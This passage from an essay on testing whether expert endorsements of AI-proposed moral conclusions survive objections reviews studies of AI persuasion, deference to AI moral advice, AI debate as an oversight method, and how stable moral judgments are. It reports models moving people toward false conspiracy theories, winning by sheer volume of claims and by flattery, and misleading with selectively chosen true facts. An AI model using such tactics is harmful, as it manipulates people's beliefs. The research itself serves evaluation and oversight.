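People who reject the conclusion should rank the objections, because those who accept it may favour objections they can already answer. Nobody should rank their own submission. Using a model instead would be risky, because it might well put the one novel objection near the bottom. All six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested ranked essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of debates.

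Step 6 is a version of the *ideological Turing test*, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. Someone passes if she can state her opponents' view so well that they take her for one of them. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people on opposite sides of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit for three reasons for their own position and three for the other side's. A reason for the other side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as with their own side's reasons. The pass rates were 54 to 71 per cent, according to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*.

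The organisers can apply the same standard to a model that writes objections by mixing its objections with the human critics' and asking people who reject the conclusion how much they agree with each one. Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be able to pass such a test on political questions, but the organisers should check for themselves whether it can.

A pass shows that an objection fairly states the other side's view, but the objection may still be weak. Many people hold their opinions for ordinary reasons and may never have thought of a subtle objection. If the organisers asked them, "Is this why you reject the conclusion?", any objection new to them would fail. The organisers should instead ask, "Now that you have read this, do you accept it as a reason to reject the conclusion?"

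The few top-ranked objections may be worth checking more strictly. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a test in which expert observers question the speaker at length, and the speaker may not leave out relevant information or make the other side look irrational. An expert who rejects Singer's conclusion could question the objecting model in this way about its version of the demandingness objection, which would probably expose any weak point before the endorsers saw the objection.

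To decide when to stop collecting objections, the organisers can use an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next objection will be new is roughly the share of objections so far that only one critic has raised. If human critics have submitted 60 objections and 12 of those match no other, the chance is about 20 per cent. The organisers might stop once it falls below 10 per cent and the raters place none of the last ten submissions in the top five.

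The estimate assumes that later critics will resemble earlier ones, so the organisers should calculate it from the human submissions alone. In the cleanliness debate, the five models all produced the same argument when nobody asked for variety. A stopping rule based on the models' arguments would have ended the search there and missed at least five other arguments from the human writers.

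## Presenting objections so that reasons do the work

A skilled enough objector can talk people out of a true conclusion. If that happens in an objection test, the reversals reflect the objector's skill and are weak evidence about whether the conclusion is true. Organisers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by controlling how endorsers read the objections, how long the texts are and who gets to reply.

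### How much does being right help?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then gave them advice on five of them. In one experiment with 420 psychology students, some discussed the five questions with GPT-4.5. The model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions with some of these students, and for the wrong answer on all four with the others. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it.

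Among students who never learned which answers were right, 48 per cent gave up their correct answer when the model arguing against it had been wrong all along, and 38 per cent did when the model had been right until then. That difference could be due to chance. Students who learned the right answer after each question took the model's record into account. In that group, 21 per cent gave up their correct answer when the model had been wrong all along, and 67 per cent did when it had been right until then. Endorsers will be more like the students who got no feedback, since ethics provides none.

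People who were already very confident did give up their first answer more often when the model was right. Jones and colleagues estimated this by pooling conversations from four experiments in which they could separate the truth of the model's answer from the model's record.

| Confidence in the first answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

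People who were 50 per cent sure abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often. Among confident people, 40 per cent kept a right answer and 23 per cent kept a wrong one. If endorsers behaved the same way, holding firm would be evidence for the conclusion only among the confident ones. Even that may be optimistic, because the analysis was exploratory and an ethicist who is 90 per cent sure of an argument she read last week may lack the background knowledge that a student who is 90 per cent sure of a right answer in physics may well have.

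*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 0–100 scale, in the three experiments that used versions of GPT-4o.

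| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model moved people towards mostly false theories about as far as it moved others away from them. But arguments against the theories more often caused very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

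The accuracy instruction weakened the misleading side far more than the other, partly because the model sometimes declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, belief still rose somewhat, since true statements can mislead if they are chosen selectively. An objecting model should get the same instruction, and someone should check both whether its facts are true and what they leave out. For example, an objection to Singer might report accurately that thieves took one shipment of food without mentioning that the other fifty arrived. But the instruction is of little use for an objection that contains no facts to check, like the claim that morality can't demand so much of us.

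AI systems can also be more persuasive than expert debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but AI systems still shifted opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI's lead was 4.1 points.

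The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at about their length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate.

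### Do people weigh moral reasons or defer?

With moral questions, researchers can at least see whether people's views move in whichever direction a model argues for. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* gives figures for the supposed ethics coach described earlier. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 9, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The paper reports that further analyses ruled out another explanation, that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway.

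The 53 participants, who were 23 on average, found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics. So asking endorsers whether an objection pressured them probably wouldn't reveal much.

People might change a moral judgment because a reason convinces them, or because they defer, accepting a view because an adviser holds it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to tell these apart in three studies of British adults, using everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

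Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable difference to people's judgments, although they rated the human as more reliable. In another study, some participants first got useless advice from the model, such as a suggestion to fix a group project with potted plants and interpretive dance. These participants trusted it less, but its later moral advice influenced them just as much.

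The last study, with 663 people, varied the reasons. Everyone read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also read sensible reasons for it, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and adding sensible reasons did not detectably increase this shift. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough.

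That conclusion may not extend to a new philosophical objection. Everyone who read about the laptop already knew that $300 is more than $200, so they may have learned little from the sensible reasons. An objection that an endorser hasn't heard before could have more effect.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), participants heard what they took to be an AI system giving unpopular answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. They went along with it more when it added a sentence or two of justification, so reasons did seem to matter. But some of the justifications mentioned principles such as double effect, and may have persuaded people by sounding learned.

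Organisers could check for deference by giving a few randomly chosen endorsers a note saying only that some respected philosophers reject the conclusion. If these endorsers change their minds as often as those who read the full objections, the reasons in the objections probably have little effect.

The participants in all these studies were students, people recruited online or other members of the public, not moral experts. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, and moral philosophers presumably enjoy it more than most. That would make them more resistant to persuasion in general, but not necessarily better at telling a sound objection from an unsound one.

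### A fixed text or a conversation

In the experiment with 420 students, conversations changed 42 per cent of final answers, and a static message changed 17 per cent. The static message gave an answer but no reason for it, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a carefully written page.

Conversation may also help people recognise good reasons. During the first four questions, in the groups without feedback, the model persuaded 81 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it was right, compared with 48 per cent when it was wrong. The static messages were no more persuasive when they were right (25 per cent) than when they were wrong (32 per cent). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that was right on one of these questions was right on all four, so its earlier answers may have affected the result.

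But having a model talk with each endorser would make the test hard to interpret. A model adapts to the person it is talking to, so 12 endorsers would hear 12 different objections. It might also win some of them over by being pleasant. Jones and colleagues found that models that flattered people in their opening message succeeded more often. They didn't assign flattery at random, though, so they can't say it was the cause.

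A fixed text with written questions would keep most of the benefit. An endorser who doesn't follow the demandingness objection could ask what it means, and the organisers could send the critic's answer to every endorser. The answers should only clarify, or the critic will end up adding new objections.

### Length

The volume of claims seems to explain much of AI's advantage, so the length of an objecting model's responses should be limited. A reasonable rule would be 500 words for the proposing model's argument and 500 for each objection, with no more than three objections. If an objection depends on facts, the objecting model could list them separately with their sources, so that they don't make the reasoning look stronger than it is.

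Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't say why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add a little support, a long list may be more likely to include something that appeals to a particular reader, or readers may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a bad way to be persuaded, so a word limit will sometimes exclude legitimate reasons. A subtle objection may also need two pages. The organisers could allow a longer text when a critic explains why she needs one, and offer the other side the same extra space.

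### Numbered premises and a single editor

Endorsers will find it easier to see what an objection attacks if the argument is in numbered steps. Singer's might look like this.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. When affluent people give to famine relief instead of buying luxuries, they prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
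4. So affluent people ought to give this money to famine relief, and it is wrong to spend it on luxuries.

The organisers should state which step each objection denies. The claim that relief causes more deaths than it prevents denies step 3, and the demandingness objection usually denies step 2. An endorser who gives up the conclusion can then say which step she now rejects. If she still accepts steps 1 to 3 and agrees that step 4 follows from them, she probably changed her mind because of something other than the objection's reasoning, and the organisers can ask her to reconsider.

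Researchers should also let an expert answer "one of these is false, but I can't say which". That can be reasonable, just as someone can know that a trick proof that 2 equals 1 is wrong without finding the error. None of these persuasion experiments tested numbered premises, so we can only guess whether numbering them would help here. Numbering may also weaken some objections, such as one that relies on a long description of a case, by reducing them to a one-line denial of a premise.

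The same editor should prepare the argument and the objections. She should remove flattery, phrases like "as any serious philosopher knows" and other signs of confidence that aren't reasons. Both sides need this editing because readers are unreliable judges of an argument's strength. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the model's arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Each side should approve the edited version of its own text, in case she has accidentally weakened it.

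Organisers should also hide who or what wrote each text. Authorship labels didn't affect persuasion in the study by Landes and colleagues, but in *A moral Turing test* people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from an AI. Hiding the author takes little effort, so organisers needn't wait for researchers to settle which result applies to ethicists.

### Time to think

Endorsers should have days to consider the objections, whereas the conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted just over a minute on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If the objections are in writing, endorsers can stop, reread them and look for replies. The organisers could ask them to wait at least three days after reading before they answer.

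During those days, some of the experts will probably ask a chatbot about the conclusion, which would expose them to further arguments that the organisers never see. The organisers should ask them not to, and afterwards ask whether they did.

A delay alone won't remove the effects of skilful persuasion. The changes in moral ratings lasted at least two weeks. In the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people the researchers contacted again shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but few organisers can wait that long.

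### One advocate or two

In the basic design, an endorser has just heard from a single advocate each time she answers. In *AI debate*, by contrast, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers before deciding. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer it has been told to defend, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

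*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change.

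This is encouraging, but less decisive than it sounds. The people who read a debate started from a lower level and finished only about nine points ahead of those who had a consultant, and with roughly 80 or 90 people in each group, chance could explain that gap. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adds some support. Its human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy on disputed factual claims, and were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate.

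Carro and colleagues also combined people's separate answers into a group answer, giving more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of the group answer rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the question together after the debate did not raise accuracy further. When copies of a single model discussed a question, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Endorsers should therefore answer before they talk to one another.

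### Debate without an answer key

These experiments used factual questions, and there is some reason to doubt that debate would also help with moral ones. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge, but that without this advantage it didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own. In ethics there is usually no hidden text to quote. The nearest thing is a consideration the endorser has overlooked, which a good opponent can point out and she can then assess for herself.

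In their earlier debates between models on contested questions, Carro and colleagues used another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. It chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating. It may have picked the better case each time, or it may have favoured one side from the start, regardless of the arguments. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Without an answer key, we can't tell which explanation is right from the consistency alone, and the same would be true of an ethicist who sided with Singer after every debate.

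Organisers can still find out whether endorsers' answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, for example by reversing the order of the two cases for half of the endorsers or having a different critic write the same objection. If the answers change, the presentation is partly influencing them. Even if the answers stay the same, the endorsers could all be making the same mistake, which is one reason to include planted conclusions.

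### Who gets the last word

When the models in those earlier debates spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said, while its own final point goes unanswered. People may be less prone to this than the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but late arguments can change their views a lot too. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a model that corrected the false claims in that case. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. The researchers also told them that the first model had misled them, so an ordinary reply would probably have had less effect.

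In the basic objection test the critics always speak last. Simply letting the proposing model reply would give it the same advantage.

The human debate experiment avoided this by having both debaters write each turn at the same time, without seeing the other's. After the endorsers have answered the objections on their own, organisers can similarly have the proposing model and the critic each write one more statement of up to 300 words, without seeing the other's. The endorsers would then read both statements on one page, in random order, and answer again.

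In the Singer example, the proposing model might write that we should distrust comfortable people's opinions about how much morality can demand, because those people benefit if it demands little. The critic might write that Singer's argument depends on our ordinary judgment about the child in the pond, so its defenders can't dismiss ordinary judgments about sacrifice when those are inconvenient. An endorser who reads both has a reason to weigh on each side.

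The proposing model should answer the objections without adding new arguments for the conclusion, since the endorsers would otherwise be judging a different case from the one they accepted. It should also be allowed to concede points. The organisers should report how many endorsers accepted the conclusion after the objections alone and how many accepted it after the exchange, and decide beforehand which figure is the main result. The second seems better, because by then both sides have had a chance to reply.

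## How often people change a view when they meet opposing arguments

To judge whether a survival rate is high, organisers need a rough idea of how many reversals to expect. If nearly everyone keeps a moral view after reading objections, good or bad, then 11 survivals out of 12 would be ordinary. Nobody has measured how often moral experts change their views in this situation, so the nearest evidence comes from laypeople deciding dilemmas, students taking an ethics course, specialists in other fields, and an author who offered money to anyone who could change his mind.

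### Reasons for and against a decision

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other one, or both, and chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. Participants were more likely to keep their decision than to change it whichever reasons they read, and their first decision predicted their final one far better than the type of reasons they read did.

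In *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, Ahmadi (2019) gave 765 volunteers in and around Tehran one of the dilemmas from that research, about whether to smother a baby. After choosing, they read seven reasons for their choice, seven against it, or all 14. They rated how good each reason was and then chose again.

*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger American study that used the same procedure with 3,001 people and five political issues: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardised school tests. The researchers chose these issues because people argue about them less than about gun control or the death penalty, and so might be more open to reasons. There were eight reasons on each side.

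| Study | Reasons people read | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi, moral dilemma | Supporting only | 2% |
| Ahmadi, moral dilemma | Opposing only | 7% |
| Ahmadi, moral dilemma | Both | 5% |
| Stanley and colleagues, political issues | Both | 8.5% |
| Stanley and colleagues, political issues | One side only, supporting or opposing | 10.4% |

The last row combines people who read opposing reasons with people who read supporting ones. Those who read opposing reasons changed their answers more often, but even if everyone who changed had read opposing reasons, only about a fifth of that group would have changed.

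If endorsers changed their views as often as the people in Tehran who read opposing reasons, a panel of 12 would produce fewer than one reversal on average, and about two panels in five would produce none. The organisers could therefore find that every endorser still accepted the conclusion without having learned much about it.

There are reasons to expect endorsers to reverse more often than the people in these experiments. Someone deciding whether to smother a baby relies on values she has held for years, whereas an endorser has recently accepted a conclusion that surprised her, and the objections may only return her to her earlier view. The experiments also presented reasons as a list, which is a poor substitute for a page of careful argument. And in the American study, opinion shifted most on the gold standard. Among people who read only reasons against their own position, support for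 it fell from 50.7 to 41.4 per cent. Most of them had probably thought little about the gold standard, and an ethicist may likewise have thought little about a novel conclusion.

Ahmadi's participants answered right after rating the reasons. Some may have already considered those reasons, in which case rating them shouldn't change their views again. Ahmadi also asked how confident participants were only after their final choice. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, but some may have started at 5 and become less confident. In an objection test, that drop would count as a partial retreat.

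Some of the changes may also have had little to do with the reasons. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that most people who changed their moral judgments between sessions didn't seem to have done so in response to reasons.

### Is it biased to prefer reasons on your own side?

In all three studies, people rated the reasons for their own side more highly. Among people in the political study who kept their position, those who read only supporting reasons gave them ratings about 1.8 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who read only opposing reasons. People who changed their position showed no clear preference of this kind.

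This doesn't by itself show bias. Someone who holds a view because the reasons for it are better ought to rate those reasons more highly. Stanley and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by looking separately at 234 people who had read reasons for both sides and said their first choice was an immediate reaction, not based on any reason. These people also preferred the reasons on their own side. The preference remained when the researchers allowed for how much people already knew and how many of the reasons were new to them.

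That makes bias more likely, but people's values could also explain how they judge the arguments. Suppose a woman who cares a great deal about animals opposes animal testing as soon as she reads the question, then finds the reasons against it more compelling than the reasons for it. Her values explain both responses, so she needn't be defending her first answer. Likewise, a utilitarian may find the demandingness objection weak for the same reasons that led her to accept Singer's conclusion.

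So organisers shouldn't use endorsers' ratings to measure how good the objections are. If 10 of 12 endorsers call an objection weak and keep the conclusion, both answers may reflect the same opinion.

### Counterexamples

People seem to change their views more when a view conflicts with their own judgment about a case. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied the principle that in life-or-death situations we should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with it quite strongly, but most also think a surgeon shouldn't kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients, even though that would save the most lives.

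In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories. For about half of the participants, the last story was the transplant case. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which was meant to make their answer hard to remember and repeat later. Among those who completed both parts of the study, agreement was about 0.8 standard deviations lower for people who had just judged the transplant case, and still about 0.6 lower some six hours later. Nobody had argued with them or told them the case was a problem for the principle.

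A second experiment with 373 people gave similar results and included some people who rated the principle only after the delay. In a random pair of these people, one who had read the transplant case and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would agree more with the principle about 67 per cent of the time. So people seem to have revised the belief without anyone prompting them to compare it with the case. In both experiments, only about a third came back for the second part. Their first ratings didn't differ reliably from those of people who dropped out, but the groups were small.

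Horne and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs than evidence someone else gives them. Organisers could use this by turning an objection into a case and asking for a judgment before revealing the case's purpose. Suppose they ask an expert who endorses Singer's strong principle whether a nurse who already gives away half her pay does wrong by taking a week's holiday. If the expert says no, the organisers can point out that the principle probably implies yes. The expert then has to revise one of their own judgments, rather than simply deciding that the critic is mistaken.

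Still, the experiments compared average agreement between groups, so they don't show how many endorsers gave up the principle. The principle was also crude. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing anyone. For those people, the transplant case may have corrected a misreading without changing their considered view. An ethicist who endorses Singer's principle has very likely already thought about its harsher consequences.

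Lowering agreement with the principle may not have been an improvement, either. Some utilitarians would keep the principle and distrust the judgment about the surgeon, as Singer keeps his principle and distrusts our ordinary standards of giving. A counterexample shows that two beliefs conflict, but people still have to work out which one to give up.

### Two minutes or a semester

An American experiment published in 2012 suggested that people respond to the quality of a moral argument if they have time to think. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who chose to have sex, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The strong argument was that our disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which weren't a risk here because the siblings used contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings had increased the amount of love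 in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had to reflect before answering.

Two larger Czech replications, with 347 and 717 participants, didn't find that pattern. So there is little evidence that a pause of a couple of minutes helps people tell strong moral arguments from weak ones. We can infer less from these studies about the several days that endorsers would have, because a reader can't do much with a difficult argument in two minutes.

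In a much longer study at Princeton, *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues followed 137 students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking the course. At the beginning and end of the semester, the students rated the morality of practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on a seven-point scale. The course presented arguments and evidence on both sides, and the instructor kept his own views private.

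Over the 12 issues the course covered, the philosophy students' ratings changed by about a quarter of a point more than the other students' did, and they were more likely to move to the opposite side of the scale. The average difference was small, but the results varied widely between issues. Views on abortion barely changed. Views changed most on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, for which the students read Singer's essay alongside a critique of utilitarianism by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The students began the course with a near-consensus on luxuries, but it had broken down by the end.

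This suggests that long exposure to arguments can change people's views about luxury spending, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use Singer's argument as an example. But the students chose the course themselves, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of it affected their views. They measured changes in any direction and didn't measure how many students accepted Singer's conclusion and later gave it up.

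Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Students who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but didn't change their views more. The researchers also had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias people, and this had almost no detectable effect. The study therefore offers mixed evidence on whether the best objections are those that give someone who accepts a conclusion reason to distrust the intuition behind it. For example, a critic could argue that our reaction to the drowning child depends on how vividly we picture her, and so is a poor guide to what we owe strangers in general.

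Oktar and colleagues think it was optimistic to expect large effects from the short experiments usual in this field. If they are right, the Tehran figures of 5 and 7 per cent may underestimate how often a determined critic with enough time could change someone's mind. An objection test lasting a few weeks falls somewhere between a short experiment and that critic's efforts. More than 7 per cent of endorsers would probably reverse, but nobody can say how many more.

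### Engineers and regulators under questioning

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, challenged the moral opinions of experts, though not experts in ethics. They interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars about two cases. In the first, the car had to hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, it could either crash into a boulder that had fallen onto the road, killing the passenger, or swerve and kill a pedestrian. After an expert answered, the interviewer tested whether the answer would change when the details did, for instance by adding people to the car or making one of the pedestrians pregnant.

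Sixteen of the 46 experts, about a third, changed their opinion in at least one of the two cases, a far larger share than in the experiments with lists of reasons. Eight of them changed it in both cases and eight in only one. Of the other 30, 13 kept their opinion in both cases, 11 wavered without settling on a new view, and six avoided the question.

That figure is not a reversal rate, though, because people can change their answer without admitting a mistake. Someone who would let the car hit one pedestrian but wants it to swerve once there is a school bus in the way may have believed all along that the car should save as many people as possible. Experts cited the number of lives both when they changed their answer and when they kept it. Others kept theirs because they thought the rules of the road settled the matter, whoever was in the car. The interviewers also tailored their challenges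 to each expert, so two experts who kept their answers may not have faced equally difficult ones.

Almost a quarter of the experts interviewed ended up unsure, neither holding firm nor reversing. One of them at first thought the car should obviously save a bus full of children, then hesitated because it would still be killing someone. An objection test should therefore keep "undecided" as an answer in the second round. Under the scoring rules described earlier, the 11 who wavered might count as reversals or as survivals with less confidence, depending on whether they would still have accepted the original sentence, so organisers would need to ask them that directly.

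### Weeks of argument about AI risk

In a longer trial, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 well-informed people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them exchange arguments for weeks in an adversarial collaboration. The typical sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at around one in a thousand, and the typical concerned participant at one in five or more.

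Neither group's median estimate changed much. At the end, the concerned group's was still more than a hundred times as high as the sceptics', and the researchers didn't think misunderstanding between the groups explained the gap. The groups agreed about much of what would happen in the near term, but differed more about the longer run and about how much evidence someone needs before taking an unprecedented danger seriously. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

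The participants were making a forecast, not a moral judgment, and some had held their views for much longer than an expert who accepts a surprising moral conclusion would have. Even so, the trial bears directly on how much it counts in a view's favour that people still hold it after hearing objections. The sceptics and the concerned group had heard much the same arguments, but their estimates were too far apart for both to be reasonable, so at least one group kept a poor estimate through weeks of capable opposition. Anyone who looked at either group alone would have seen intelligent people consider the strongest objections and keep their view.

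The researchers' explanation also suggests asking endorsers how much weight they give to common moral opinion. If two ethicists disagree about Singer because one requires much stronger evidence to overturn that opinion, another objection about distance or fairness won't settle the disagreement. The organisers could ask every expert this question at the start, and later check whether the answers are better than the objections at predicting which experts keep their view.

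### The Moral Landscape Challenge

In 2013 the writer Sam Harris offered $2,000 for the best short essay against the thesis of his book *The Moral Landscape*. The book argues that morality is about the wellbeing of conscious creatures, and that science can in principle answer moral questions because it can study facts about wellbeing. If an essay persuaded Harris to give up the thesis, he would say so publicly and pay its writer $20,000.

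More than 400 people entered. The judge, Russell Blackford, was a philosopher who had criticised Harris's book. He chose an essay by Ryan Born, who taught philosophy.

Born objected that the most important step in Harris's argument isn't scientific. Science may be able to show which policies increase wellbeing, but not that we ought to value wellbeing. Harris had compared his view with medicine, which assumes without proof that health is worth having. Born replied in effect that the comparison supports the objection. Medical research shows how to become healthier, but no medical researcher claims to have discovered scientifically that we should value health, whereas Harris had claimed that science could determine human values.

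Harris answered that every science depends on values it can't prove. Physicists have to care about evidence and logical consistency, and physics is still considered a science even though no experiment shows that we ought to care about them. Harris thought it was at least as safe to start from the claim that the worst possible misery for everyone would be bad. He also used "science" broadly, without sharply separating it from philosophy. He kept his thesis, and Born received the $2,000. The two men also began a moderated exchange but abandoned it.

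The challenge was a good way to find objections, because it was open to anyone, paid for quality, and had a critic of the thesis pick the winner. It was a much weaker test of the thesis, because Harris would probably have held firm even if the thesis were false. He had written the book, had defended it in public for years, and alone decided whether he had changed his mind. Before the result, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had publicly predicted that Harris wouldn't.

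Born's objection was also familiar to Harris, who had considered it when he wrote the book. It belongs to a debate, going back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, about whether anyone can derive what ought to be from what is.

Harris's reply is more informative than the fact that he kept his view. He said what he thought was wrong with the objection, as Mill would have required, so other people can judge his answer. The answer is reasonable if "science" includes philosophical reasoning about what to value, but then the thesis is less surprising, because few of his critics would deny that careful reasoning in this broad sense can help answer moral questions. If "science" means what researchers do in laboratories and surveys, the thesis is surprising and Born's objection seems to succeed. Harris had used the word broadly from the start, so his reply wasn't a retreat. Still, organisers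 of an objection test would have had to settle the meaning before asking anyone to endorse the sentence, or some endorsers would have accepted one thesis while the critics attacked another.

A better test could have used the same winning essay with some of the many readers who accepted the thesis of Harris's book but had never defended it in print. Organisers could have recorded these readers' answers privately, then asked them again after they had read Born's essay and Harris's reply.

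## Control groups, and calculating what a survival is worth

If readers who accepted Harris's thesis had dropped it after reading Born's essay, they might have dropped it anyway. People often answer the same moral question differently a week later, even when nobody has argued with them. To measure the objections' effect, organisers need a comparison group of endorsers who haven't read them. They also need to know how often endorsers keep a conclusion that is wrong.

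### How much answers move when nobody argues

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people in Britain and the United States six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a bystander can divert it into a room with one. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.66. People changed 49 per cent of their ratings, and 14 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint.

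The 14 per cent matters more than the 49 per cent for an objection test, because an endorser who moves one step along the scale usually still endorses the conclusion. Ratings that crossed the line moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so they did not come mostly from people near the middle.

Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, the changes mostly hadn't lasted, and people who had crossed the line once were more likely to cross it again. Fewer than a fifth of the crossings came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

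If endorsers were this changeable, a panel of 12 would lose one or two members on average between rounds even if they heard no objections, and the chance of losing at least one would be 84 per cent. The 14 per cent is also twice the share of people in the Tehran experiment who switched after reading seven reasons against their choice. The Tehran participants answered both times in one sitting, so they could easily remember and repeat their first answer. Survival rates from tests with different delays are therefore hard to compare.

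How often people change their answers depends heavily on the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of two studies, 82 participants chose their usual patient at least 99 per cent of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time in cases that divided them. The lower figures imply that any two of a person's answers to the same case would differ about a fifth of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 404 people, who departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when some of the patients' features favoured one patient and some the other. A surprising moral conclusion is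 much more like the cases that divided people than the ones on which nearly everyone agreed.

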